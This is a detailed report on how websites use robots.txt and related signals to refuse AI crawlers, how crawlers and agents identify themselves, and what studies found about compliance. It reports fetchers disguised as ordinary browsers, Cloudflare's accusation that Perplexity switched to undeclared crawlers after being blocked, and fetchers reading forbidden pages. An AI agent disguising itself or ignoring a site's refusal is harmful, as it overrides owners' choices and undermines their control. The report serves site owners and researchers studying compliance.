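Every rule in robots.txt applies to a web address. If the *Gazette* sells a photograph to 40 other newspapers, its refusal covers only the copy on its own site. A developer who collects the photograph from a newspaper that has published no refusal has not violated any robots.txt file, even though the *Gazette* objects.

A preference in the page's headers has much the same weakness. The headers are not part of the image file, so the preference is lost when someone saves the photograph and uploads it elsewhere. The AIPREF group's charter, on IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, therefore also allows preferences inside a file's metadata, which stays with copies until somebody removes it. The EU's proposed registry of fingerprints could still identify a copy without its metadata.

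For a large website, rules tied to a web address are far more practical than marks in individual works. One file can cover a million pages, the publisher can change it in a minute, and a crawler can read it before copying anything. Marks require editing every file, and a crawler has to download a picture to find the mark. The owner also cannot update copies already in circulation. Publishers whose pictures or articles are widely reprinted probably need both kinds of signal.

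Neither kind of refusal removes anything from a dataset that a developer has already built. Spawning's ai.txt partly solves this for datasets that consist of links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Software checks the file when it downloads the pictures, so a new refusal can still apply to an old list of links.

Under the August version of the companion draft, as Hidaka quotes it, usage preferences apply only to pages that a crawler may fetch. So if the *Gazette* bars crawlers from its archive and a developer gets the articles from another source, the *Gazette* has expressed no preference in its robots.txt file about training on those copies.

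### Refusing on someone else's behalf

A robots.txt file contains no signature and no proof that its author owns anything on the site. Whoever controls the server can refuse AI crawlers on behalf of everyone whose work is there. That may be the site's administrator, a hosting company, a service such as Cloudflare or an intruder. Keller and Thomson warn developers to infer only that the preference came from the server, because it could reflect the wishes of the server's operator or of someone else.

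A website that copies the *Gazette*'s articles without permission could therefore publish a refusal for them, or an invitation to train on them. The invitation seems more harmful, because a developer who relied on it would use the articles against their owner's wishes. A false refusal could interfere with a real permission. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, if a developer has conflicting preferences for the same work and no other way to resolve them, the refusal takes precedence, though a contract with the owner would probably override it.

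Developers could ask for better evidence. One proposal from July 2026, also on the IETF's list, would use signed digital credentials to express permissions that lift a refusal. Demanding similar proof for every refusal would be excessive, because a false robots.txt file usually denies a developer some text that it could find elsewhere, while a false emblem can protect an arms store. Requiring signatures would mainly stop small sites with no technical staff from refusing crawlers.

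A more common problem is probably that creators cannot refuse at all. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After learning about it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, but artists often lacked the technical means to edit the file. Most also did not trust AI companies to respect it.

### How many sites refuse

Nearly every website has a robots.txt file, but the share that refuses AI crawlers depends heavily on the kind of site. *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, an analysis of HTTP Archive data, found a file with at least one rule on 94% of nearly 13 million sites in July 2025. Almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot. Some of these rules were only partial refusals. The video site Vimeo, for example, blocked GPTBot from most of its site but let it read the marketing pages.

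News publishers refuse much more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that the files of 60.0% of 3,179 reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of 493 sites known for misinformation. Archived copies show that the reputable sites' share rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. If crawlers comply, AI companies may be collecting a larger share of their material from unreliable sites, though the study did not measure what any model was trained on.

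Startups have little reason to refuse AI crawlers, and few do. When Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 young business software and finance companies on 7 October 2026, 18 (3.2%) refused a training crawler and three (0.5%) refused an AI search crawler. Fifteen refused training but allowed AI search. Mehri and colleagues have a commercial interest because they run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. However, they fixed their method before collecting most of the data and have released the results for each site.

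These figures don't measure how many owners are happy for AI companies to use their work. The 82.1% of startups that did not name any AI crawler could have left them out through approval, indifference or ignorance. Liu and colleagues also found that some popular sites had removed their restrictions, probably because they had signed licensing deals with AI companies.

### Mistakes in the file

The most common weakness is an incomplete list of crawlers. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* found that popular sites mostly name only the best-known AI services. About 578,000 sites had rules for GPTBot within four months of OpenAI documenting it in August 2023. Rules for ClaudeBot first appeared that December, on 2,382 sites. Some platforms, apparently including Squarespace and Cloudflare, automatically add crawler names to their customers' files. This keeps the list current, but the refusal may reflect the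 platform's choice rather than the customer's.

Some site owners don't realise they have no working robots.txt file. Of the 496 files that Mehri and colleagues could read, 11 were ordinary web pages, which contain no rules and so allow everything. Another seven sites returned codes such as 403, possibly from a firewall, and these responses also count as no restrictions.

Small differences in spelling also matter. Crawlers normally distinguish capital letters from lowercase in paths, so a rule for /archive/ does not cover /Archive/. Google recommends percent-encoding paths that contain non-English characters, which replaces each of those characters with a code. The proposed Content-Usage line is stricter. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, the quotation marks in *search="n"* mean that it expresses no preference, and the capital letters in *Train-AI=n* make the whole line unreadable, including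 any correct preferences on it. A site owner who made either mistake would get no error message.

Site owners may also worry about accidentally blocking search when they only meant to refuse training. Mehri and colleagues checked the 569 sites for two signs of this mistake, one of which was a file that blocks an AI search crawler but allows search in another line. They found neither sign on any site.

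## Identifying the crawler or agent and the rules that cover it

A hospital that publishes a digital emblem must prove its identity, but an attacker can read the emblem anonymously. On the web, anyone can publish a refusal to be crawled, but the site relies on the crawler to identify itself truthfully.

The *Harbour Gazette*'s rule for GPTBot works only if OpenAI's software looks for that name in robots.txt. The editor can search the server's logs to find out whether GPTBot obeyed, but only if the crawler gave that name when it requested pages. If it identified itself as an ordinary browser, its visits would look like a reader's, and a firewall rule against GPTBot would not block it. About 13% of 668,523 websites had rules for named AI crawlers in September 2026, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

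### Names and addresses

Web clients describe themselves in a line of text called the *User-Agent*. OpenAI's documented line for its training crawler includes "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to a page about the crawler. The line is easy to send, and the large AI companies publish the names they use, but it doesn't prove who sent it because any program can send any text. Meunier and Major (2026) add in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent working through a real browser may need to use the line to name that browser so that pages display properly, even if the line is also meant to tell sites that it is an agent.

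A site can also check the network address a request came from. A stranger can easily copy GPTBot's name, but it is much harder to borrow OpenAI's address, because the server sends the page back to the address that asked for it. OpenAI publishes a separate list of addresses for each of its crawlers. Google does the same for groups of crawlers and updates its lists daily. It also offers a check through the domain name system, which PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* (2026) describes:

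1. The site looks up which domain name belongs to the address.
2. It checks that the name ends in one of Google's domains, such as google.com.
3. It looks up the address for that name and checks that it is the one that sent the request.

The last step is necessary because whoever controls an address can usually make the first lookup return any name they like.

A match shows that the request came from a machine on the company's list, but it may not show who controls that machine. A cloud provider can rent the same address to one customer this month and another the next. Google uses one hostname pattern for fetchers it controls and another for fetchers its cloud customers own, so a site has to check which pattern matched.

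Checking addresses takes little effort for a site that automates it, but it may be a greater burden for the crawler's operator. Meunier and Major describe buying a dedicated block of addresses as expensive and slow, and the block may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. Checking addresses is still the normal method in 2026. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* calls checks by name and address the de facto standard.

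Anthropic warns that blocking its crawlers' IP addresses may not reliably opt a site out, because the crawlers then can't read the site's robots.txt.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a newer method that ties a request to a cryptographic key instead of an address. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. It works as follows:

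1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed location on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few facts, including the site it is contacting and when the signature expires.
3. It adds three lines to the request, which contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the web address where the site can find the public key.
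4. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps the key for later visits.

Willison, a software developer, found these lines in August 2025 when he examined a request from ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for its users. The User-Agent line named only Chrome, and at first he thought this was dishonest. But another line gave chatgpt.com as the place to find the key. The signature covered the site, the page and the type of request, and was valid for an hour. Anyone who intercepted the request could have sent it again within that hour, but could not have used the signature to fetch a different page. The request also contained a one-time code, so a site that kept a record of the codes it had received could reject the copy.

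Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare recommends a signature lifetime of about a minute because it does not check for repeated codes. If someone steals a private key, the crawler's operator can only remove the matching public key from its website. Sites that have saved a copy of the public key will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh that copy.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed the request. A site can use this to recognise the same operator on later visits, even if the operator changes its IP addresses or replaces its keys. The site still has to know who controls that web address, because a scraper can register a domain that sounds like a well-known AI company and sign every request correctly.

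This takes modest effort on both sides. The operator has to keep a key secret and host a small file, and the site has to check signatures or pay a company such as Cloudflare to do it. Neither has to contact the other first, which makes this more practical than agreeing on a password with every website.

Adoption of request signing is growing but incomplete. ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as does Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service other companies use to run agents. Google documented its own trial on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, its fetcher for agents that browse on a user's behalf, and tells sites to keep checking IP addresses as well.

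Meta began signing some requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, relays this finding from Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection. The signed requests came from Muse, Meta's personal assistant, and from one of Meta's search crawlers. Muse had not previously identified itself. Segura saw relatively few signed requests and did not mention Meta's training crawler among them.

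The *Gazette* can therefore infer very little from a missing signature in 2026. It could reasonably treat a signed request as better evidence of identity, but rejecting every unsigned request would block most honest crawlers and all its human readers.

### Borrowed names and disguised visitors

Some bots impersonate known crawlers because many sites let those crawlers in. A site that wants to appear in Google Search will usually admit any bot that uses the name Googlebot, unless it also checks the IP address. Impersonation also harms the company whose name is used. If the *Gazette* finds "GPTBot" in its logs on a forbidden page, it can't fairly blame OpenAI until it has compared the IP address with OpenAI's list. Google warns in its documentation that others can fake its crawlers' names, and gives impersonation as one reason for testing signatures.

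AI services can also look like ordinary browsers. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up websites and asked AI services questions about the pages. They put a different tag in the web addresses they gave each service, so they could recognise its requests whatever name it used. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers sent their own names, but the fetcher of xAI (the maker of Grok) sent the User-Agent line of a browser on a Mac. It also made a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks in total, and only 38 of 100 randomly chosen requests came from hosting providers. A site without such tags would have little chance of recognising this traffic as xAI's.

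An agent can look like a browser without being disguised. ChatGPT agent sent a browser's name but signed its requests, and some agents do run in the user's own browser. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns public services that when software is doing the clicking, they may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Amazon complained partly about this problem with Perplexity's shopping assistant, which did not identify itself.

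Sites can try to detect such agents from their behaviour. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that agents differ from people, and from each other, in how they type, scroll and move the mouse. Its method detected all seven agents in a case study, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one. But a site using this method would also have to record its human visitors' movements, and agents could change their behaviour.

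#### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

The best-known accusation that an AI company disguised its crawlers dates from August 2025. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had refused its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes Cloudflare's test. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites' content when asked.

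Corral and colleagues report that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, more requests arrived labeled as an ordinary Chrome browser, from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. They estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

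Perplexity denied the accusation, and a spokesman dismissed Cloudflare's post as a sales pitch. The company said on its blog that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, an outside service that runs automated browsers, for Perplexity's own. It also argued that an assistant opening a page to answer a user's question is not crawling.

Cloudflare sells protection against bots. It identified the undeclared traffic indirectly, using machine learning and network signals, so it could have attributed some of BrowserBase's requests to Perplexity. That wouldn't easily explain the results from the test sites, which were new and hidden, because Perplexity itself gave detailed answers about them. Even if Perplexity is right that a fetcher may ignore robots.txt when a user asks a question, that doesn't justify changing the fetcher's name after a site has blocked it.

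Corral and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read the refusal in robots.txt and stopped. OpenAI changed its policy four months later.

### The dispute over user-triggered fetchers

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity claim an exemption from robots.txt when they fetch a page in response to a user's question, but Anthropic does not. *Perplexity-User* (Can AI See It) quotes Perplexity's documentation, and PPC Land (2026) gives the dates when the other three companies changed or clarified theirs.

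| Company | Fetcher | Current wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply" | Changed 9 December 2025 |
| Google | Google-Agent and others | "generally ignore robots.txt rules" | Google-Agent added 20 March 2026 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | "Because a user requested the fetch, this fetcher generally ignores robots.txt rules" | Undated |
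| Anthropic | Claude-User | "honoring industry standard directives in robots.txt" | Clarified 25 February 2026 |

A sentence in OpenAI's earlier documentation presented robots.txt as a way to manage all three of its main crawlers. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, the December revision of that sentence mentioned only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. The phrase "may not apply" is vague because it does not tell a site owner when the rules do apply. Google's exemption already covered other tools, and the March change extended it to Google's AI agents. Chen and colleagues note that xAI's documentation does not address the question.

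Anthropic's promise covers its training crawler, its search crawler and Claude-User. Anthropic describes the browsers that Claude operates for users, called Claude-Agent, on a separate page, so site owners can't assume that the promise covers them too.

#### A person with a browser

Supporters of the exemption see the fetcher as a stand-in for a person. No Hacks, a podcast about preparing websites for AI agents, compares using one to typing an address into Chrome, which fetches the page regardless of robots.txt. The 1994 definition of a robot, which leaves out single-page fetchers, also supports this view.

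Google's list of user-triggered fetchers also includes Read Aloud, which turns web pages into speech, and a tool that previews links in text messages. If robots.txt applied to every program that acts for a user, a newspaper that barred all crawlers would also stop Read Aloud from reading its articles to people who cannot see the screen, which few publishers probably intend.

#### Software reading for software

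Chen and colleagues point out that an AI fetcher, unlike a browser, gives the page to software instead of showing it to the user. This arguably brings the fetcher under robots.txt. The software rewrites the page before the model reads it, and the user sees only the answer. A newspaper pays to serve the page, but the reader may never see its advertisements or other articles.

The user often hasn't asked for a particular page either. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a flood may never have heard of the *Gazette*. OpenAI's phrase "initiated by a user" is accurate in that the user's question starts the process, but the software chooses which pages to open.

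Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered one user's question from a copy of a page they had fetched for another. This weakens the comparison with a personal browser, which doesn't keep pages to show to other people. They also cite Cloudflare data showing that fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants increased more than 15-fold during 2025.

The exemption seems reasonable when a user pastes in a link and only that user receives the result. It is much less convincing when an assistant chooses the pages itself and reuses them for other people. A site can't separate these cases in robots.txt, because ChatGPT-User handles both. AI companies already use different names for their training and search crawlers, and could do the same for these two cases.

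#### What a site can do now

A site currently loses more than it gains by refusing both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. OpenAI will leave it out of ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a plain link, but may still open its pages when users ask questions. A site that refuses Claude-User can expect Anthropic to stop fetching its pages for users, though Anthropic warns that this may make the site less visible.

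Owners who want a firmer refusal than robots.txt can block crawlers and agents. In July 2026, Cloudflare introduced separate controls for search, training and agents, and it counts ChatGPT-User as an agent. Since 15 September, it has blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements if the domain is new to its service. It reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Such a block works whether or not the operator follows robots.txt, but only if Cloudflare recognises the agent.

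### What a signed identity would not solve

A client can identify itself honestly with a signature and still ignore a site's refusal. Google-Agent already signs some requests, and Google's policy allows it to ignore refusals. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign or has permission. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, likewise argues that the new identity systems help a site identify a visitor but not decide whether to admit it.

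An agent with a bad reputation can also set up a new web address and start again. Meunier and Major didn't design the draft protocol to prevent this, because they intended it for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

Signed requests still make it easier to hold operators to their promises. If a company signs its requests and then breaks its published policy, it can't blame an impostor unless someone has stolen its key. Cloudflare can also take away a misbehaving bot's trusted status, which matters because more than 20% of web domains use its network. But these measures give operators a reason to behave well only if sites treat identified agents better than anonymous ones.

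de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, sent two kinds of automated visitor, both of which openly identified themselves, to 555 merchants' websites. Neither could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%). Such failures give developers an incentive to make their agents look like customers' browsers. An IETF presentation about Google's reCAPTCHA described agents as "guilty by association", because security systems associate automation with abuse.

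#### The person behind the agent

A signature may also identify the wrong party for the site's purposes. Amazon's AgentCore signs requests with its own key, so a site learns that a request came through Amazon but not which customer's agent sent it. Amazon plans to offer separate keys for each customer.

The same problem arises when millions of people use one assistant. If one of them abuses a shop's returns policy, the shop can either block the whole assistant or put up with the abuse. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a possible solution, a code called a Hashed User ID that would let the shop act against one account. A coalition whose members have not been named publicly is taking the wider problem of agent identity to the IETF.

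Such a code would need careful design, because sites could combine their records to track a user who had the same code everywhere. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's view that a system for limiting traffic can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Meunier and Major's protocol neither tries to identify human users nor offers anonymous authentication.

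#### Small and private agents

Anyone with a domain can sign requests, but many sites will rely on a security company's list of trusted signers. Agent Community objects that Cloudflare's list is centralised. Operators have to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes them if they become inactive. A university project that visits a few hundred pages a month could have too little traffic to qualify, even if it signs every request.

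These thresholds help keep new scrapers off the list, but they also favour large AI companies, whose agents sites already know. Cloudflare's influence may also grow. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and browser makers support another Cloudflare protocol for deciding which agents to trust.

Someone who runs a private agent on a home computer could buy a domain and sign the agent's requests with their own key, but that domain would then appear in the logs of every site the agent visited. If the agent has only one user, the domain identifies that person almost as well as a name would.

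Sites can avoid some of these problems by asking for identification only when it matters. Loosemore recommends that services check who runs an agent and what its user has allowed before they carry out a consequential request. He also recommends limits that work when software does not identify itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user. A bank has good reason to require identification before it transfers money, but a newspaper has much less reason to require it from a private agent reading one public article. The newspaper could simply limit how many pages any visitor can fetch in an hour.

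## Measuring whether crawlers and AI agents comply

The *Harbour Gazette* can learn from a verified name who visited its website, but not whether the visitor obeyed robots.txt. The editor can test that by changing a rule and watching the server's log. Researchers have run such tests on university websites, on small sites built for the purpose and on pages designed to catch AI assistants. Their results range from perfect compliance to almost none, partly because crawlers behave differently and partly because the researchers counted different things.

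### How to run a test

Suppose the editor wants to know whether AI crawlers would respect a refusal for part of the site. A sound test would go like this:

1. Publish two similar folders of new articles, and link to both from pages that crawlers already visit.
2. Allow everything for two weeks. Log the time, network address, User-Agent, page and response for every request, including requests for robots.txt itself.
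3. Refuse one folder and change nothing else.
4. Work out which client sent each request, using its name together with its address or signature.
5. Compare requests for the refused folder with those from the first two weeks, and with those for the other folder.

The second folder helps the editor tell whether the new rule caused a drop in requests. If a crawler cuts back its visits to the whole site in week three, its requests for both folders will fall, and the editor will know that the rule was not the reason.

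Step 4 can fail when clients don't identify themselves. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) warns that AI browsers and tools such as Perplexity's Comet look like Chrome in a site's log. A test that covers only clients using their own names will therefore miss the ones most likely to misbehave. Testers can solve this for an AI assistant by asking it about a web address that nobody else has, but there is no equally easy method for crawlers that find pages by themselves.

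A compliant crawler can appear to violate robots.txt for up to a day after the file changes if it uses a cached copy, so compliance measurements should exclude that day.

Saved copies of the articles cause a similar problem. If an assistant quotes an article from the refused folder, it may have got the text from another website, or from a copy it fetched while the folder was still open. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's service kept answering from an old copy of a page for about 30 minutes after a change, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more. The tester therefore needs a matching request in the log, as well as the answer, to prove a breach.

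A client that never requests the refused pages isn't necessarily complying, because it may not have visited the site at all. Liu and colleagues ran two test sites for six months, but only nine of the 21 AI crawlers on their list visited, so they could not determine whether the other 12 comply.

### How the denominator changes the result

Suppose the *Gazette* refuses all crawlers access to its archive. The invented counts below cover the week before the change and a week after it, leaving out the first day.

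| Client | Archive requests before | Robots.txt requests after | Requests for permitted pages after | Archive requests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | 900 | 20 | 9,480 | 0 |
| Search crawler | 40 | 10 | 385 | 0 |
| Assistant's fetcher | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Link previewer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The four clients made 10,000 requests after the change, and 50 of them broke the rule. The editor could report any of these figures:

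| What the editor counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that broke no rule | 9,950 of 10,000 | 99.5% |
| Fall in archive requests | From 990 to 50 | 94.9% |
| Clients that stayed out of the archive | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The same, among clients that used the archive before | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| The fetcher's requests that broke no rule | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Clients that read robots.txt | 2 of 4 | 50% |

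The first figure is high mainly because the training crawler made so many requests for other pages. The third counts the link previewer as avoiding the archive, although it had never visited it. The fall in archive requests is the most useful figure if the editor wants to know whether the refusal protects the archive, but separate results for each client are better for deciding which companies to trust. The fetcher made the same number of archive requests as before, so the rule seems to have had no effect on it.

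The log has no entry for a page that a crawler decided not to fetch. Every archive request logged after the change is a breach, so the compliance rate among those requests would always be zero. Compliance therefore has to be measured against the baseline.

A breach rate can also rise when the client's behaviour stays the same. Suppose 40 of the fetcher's 50 permitted requests were for news stories. If the editor refused those as well, the share of the fetcher's requests that broke a rule would rise from 50% to 90%.

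### Three rules on a university website

The largest controlled study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), analysed 40 days of logs from 36 websites run by the researchers' university. The logs covered about 3.9 million requests and 130 bots that identified themselves by name. The researchers changed the robots.txt file on only one site, a busy one, and kept each version in place for two weeks.

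The first version left almost everything open and served as the baseline. The second specified a 30-second delay between requests. The third limited most crawlers to one folder, */page-data/*, and the fourth disallowed the whole site for them. At the university's request, eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Microsoft's bingbot, were exempt from the last two.

The table gives the average scores for some kinds of bot, weighted by how many requests each bot made. SEO crawlers collect data for search marketing. Headless browsers run without a visible window, and scrapers often use them.

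| Kind of bot | 30-second wait | One folder only | Whole site refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| SEO crawlers | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Search engine crawlers | 77.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average for all kinds | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

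Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. This is true of the overall averages, but AI assistants and AI data scrapers scored highest under the strictest rule.

The three columns also measure different things. For the waiting rule, the score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and a client that made only one request counts as compliant. For the one-folder rule, it is the share of requests that went to that folder or to robots.txt. For the rule that put the whole site off limits, it is the share of requests that went to robots.txt, which bots were still allowed to request. A crawler that requested robots.txt 99 times and one article would score 99%, while one that requested each once would score 50%.

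The waiting rule is the weakest test, partly because it isn't in the official standard and many bots already left long gaps between requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User scored 91.0%, but it had scored slightly higher before the rule existed, so its score doesn't show that it followed the rule. GPTBot scored only 63.4%, but this was clearly above its baseline. BrightEdge's crawler scored 100% without requesting robots.txt, then scored zero when the site refused it entirely.

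The 18.6% average for search engine crawlers is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues list five such crawlers individually, and all of them scored at least 36%, so others must have lowered the average. If those others included the exempt crawlers, the average counts some visits that the site had permitted.

Kim and colleagues also compared the site's scores only with its own baseline, not with traffic to sites whose rules stayed the same. Visits from Apple's crawler and from YisouSpider, which belongs to a Chinese search engine, rose and fell sharply during those weeks for unknown reasons, and such changes could be mistaken for responses to a new rule. They are less likely to explain the clearest results, such as GPTBot requesting only robots.txt after the full refusal.

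#### Bots that don't read the file

In each of the last two tests, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. On three other sites, Kim and colleagues also found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers read the file at least once in every week of the study. The rest weren't necessarily using old rules, because an assistant's fetcher doesn't need to read the file in a week when nobody asks about the site. Still, some clients may be slow to detect a new refusal.

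Bots impersonating other bots explain a little of the noncompliance. Kim and colleagues looked for bots that sent over 90% of their requests from one network and treated requests from any other network as suspicious. They flagged requests under 18 bots' names, but usually only a handful for each. For Googlebot, they flagged 33 out of 9,103 requests. The real number of impostors was probably higher, because the university's security tools had already removed some. But the method can also flag legitimate requests. It flagged some from AhrefsBot, a marketing crawler, because they came from outside its main network, even though the other network was named after Ahrefs.

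Known bots accounted for 317,532 of the 761,956 visits in the university's logs. The rest came from people and from bots that did not give a recognisable name. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate for those bots because their visits cannot be separated from people's.

### Two small sites that refused AI crawlers

Liu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a simpler test. They used two sites, one that refused all crawlers with a single rule and another that listed the AI crawlers by name. They linked to both from their own web pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025.

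Seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, which was odd because ChatGPT-User is supposed to act on a user's request and the researchers had not made one.

The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they largely agree about the AI crawlers that appear in both.

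| Crawler | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, whole site refused |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Obeyed | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Obeyed | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Obeyed when researchers triggered it | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Ignored the file | 2.8% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Obeyed | 4.3% |

The overall results differ mainly because Kim and colleagues included many bots unrelated to AI companies, such as headless browsers and general programming tools, and gave more weight to the busiest bots. Liu and colleagues gave each AI crawler one verdict, however many pages it requested. Their sites were also new and refused AI crawlers from the start. The university's site had been open, so crawlers already had lists of its pages to revisit.

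The real disagreement is over Applebot. The university's file allowed Googlebot by name but did not mention Applebot. A crawler that follows Googlebot's rules when its own name is missing from a file would have treated this as permission. That might explain Applebot's low score, though Kim and colleagues do not discuss this.

#### Apps inside ChatGPT

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also tested assistants by asking them to open the pages that robots.txt disallowed. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and did not fetch the pages.

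They then tried the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's app store. Some of these apps fetch web pages with software run by other companies. The researchers compared domains and network addresses to trace the requests to 23 separate fetchers. Only one read the file and obeyed it. Another had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, a third usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it.

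Users may think of the apps in OpenAI's store as part of ChatGPT, but OpenAI's promises about its own crawlers evidently did not bind the apps' developers. If researchers counted fetchers instead of requests, these 20 would make AI assistants look almost entirely non-compliant, even if hardly anyone used the apps.

### AI search agents in autumn 2026

Chen and colleagues ran their tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They asked OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models questions through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), and tested ten consumer apps by hand. They had planned to test Google's API the same way, but left it out of the main tests because its page-reading tool reported errors even after downloading a whole page.

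Each question included the address of a page on one of the researchers' two websites, with the tag that let them trace requests to a service. They also hid an unguessable code in each page. If the answer contained the code, the service must have read the page. To find out whether the service was reusing a saved copy, they asked for a second code on the same page and checked whether a new request arrived.

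| Service | Name its fetcher used | Requested robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Never |
| xAI | A browser on a Mac | No request that the researchers could identify |

Anthropic's fetcher read the file less than a second before its first page request, then kept the rules for about an hour. A new refusal could therefore take up to an hour to reach it.

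The result for xAI is less certain than the one for OpenAI. A fetcher requests robots.txt automatically, at an address the tester cannot tag. If xAI's software had requested it under a browser's name, the researchers could not have told that request from any other visitor's.

Both websites allowed every crawler to fetch everything, so the test shows who read the file but not who would have obeyed a refusal. Chen and colleagues go further and write that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt". This is a reasonable inference for OpenAI, since a fetcher that never reads the rules can follow them only if it gets them another way, perhaps from another of the company's crawlers. For Anthropic, the test doesn't show whether Claude-User would have obeyed a refusal. Changing one line in the file to refuse access would have settled the question for both companies.

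#### The consumer apps

People mostly use these services through apps, which may fetch pages differently from the APIs. Of the ten apps, one requested robots.txt before its first page and five did not. Two fetched no pages, and the results for the other two were unclear.

Meta AI was one of the unclear cases. A request under the name of one of Meta's fetchers arrived just before the app's page request, but from a different address. The Claude app may have relied on cached rules, because Anthropic's fetcher had read the file 51 minutes earlier and keeps the rules for about an hour. The researchers could have avoided this problem by giving each app a new domain, but every domain costs money and takes time to set up.

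### One fetcher over two years

ChatGPT-User appears in more of these tests than any other fetcher, with conflicting results. In a small test described in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues set up a server that allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except in one folder, then told ChatGPT to summarise a page in that folder. The server log for 28 March 2025 shows that the fetcher requested robots.txt and the forbidden page within the same second.

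| Date | Tester | What the site refused | What ChatGPT-User did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Liu and colleagues | The whole site | Read the file and stayed out |
| February–March 2025 | Kim and colleagues | Everything except one folder | Kept to the rule in 13.1% of requests |
| February–March 2025 | Kim and colleagues | The whole site | Requested only robots.txt |
| 28 March 2025 | Cui and colleagues | One folder | Read the file, then fetched a forbidden page |
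| August 2025 | Cloudflare | The whole site | Read the file and stopped |
| September–November 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Never requested the file |

In these tests from 2024 and 2025, ChatGPT-User stayed out when a site refused it completely, but not when the site refused only some pages. Perhaps the fetcher checked only whether the whole site was closed and ignored rules about particular folders. GPTBot's scores in the university study fit this explanation, at 30.5% when one folder was open and 100% when the whole site was closed. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the one unprompted visit in Liu and colleagues' logs.

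The 2026 result fits OpenAI's policy change in December 2025, when the company stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. Results from before that change are now a poor guide to what this fetcher does.

### Figures from companies that sell protection

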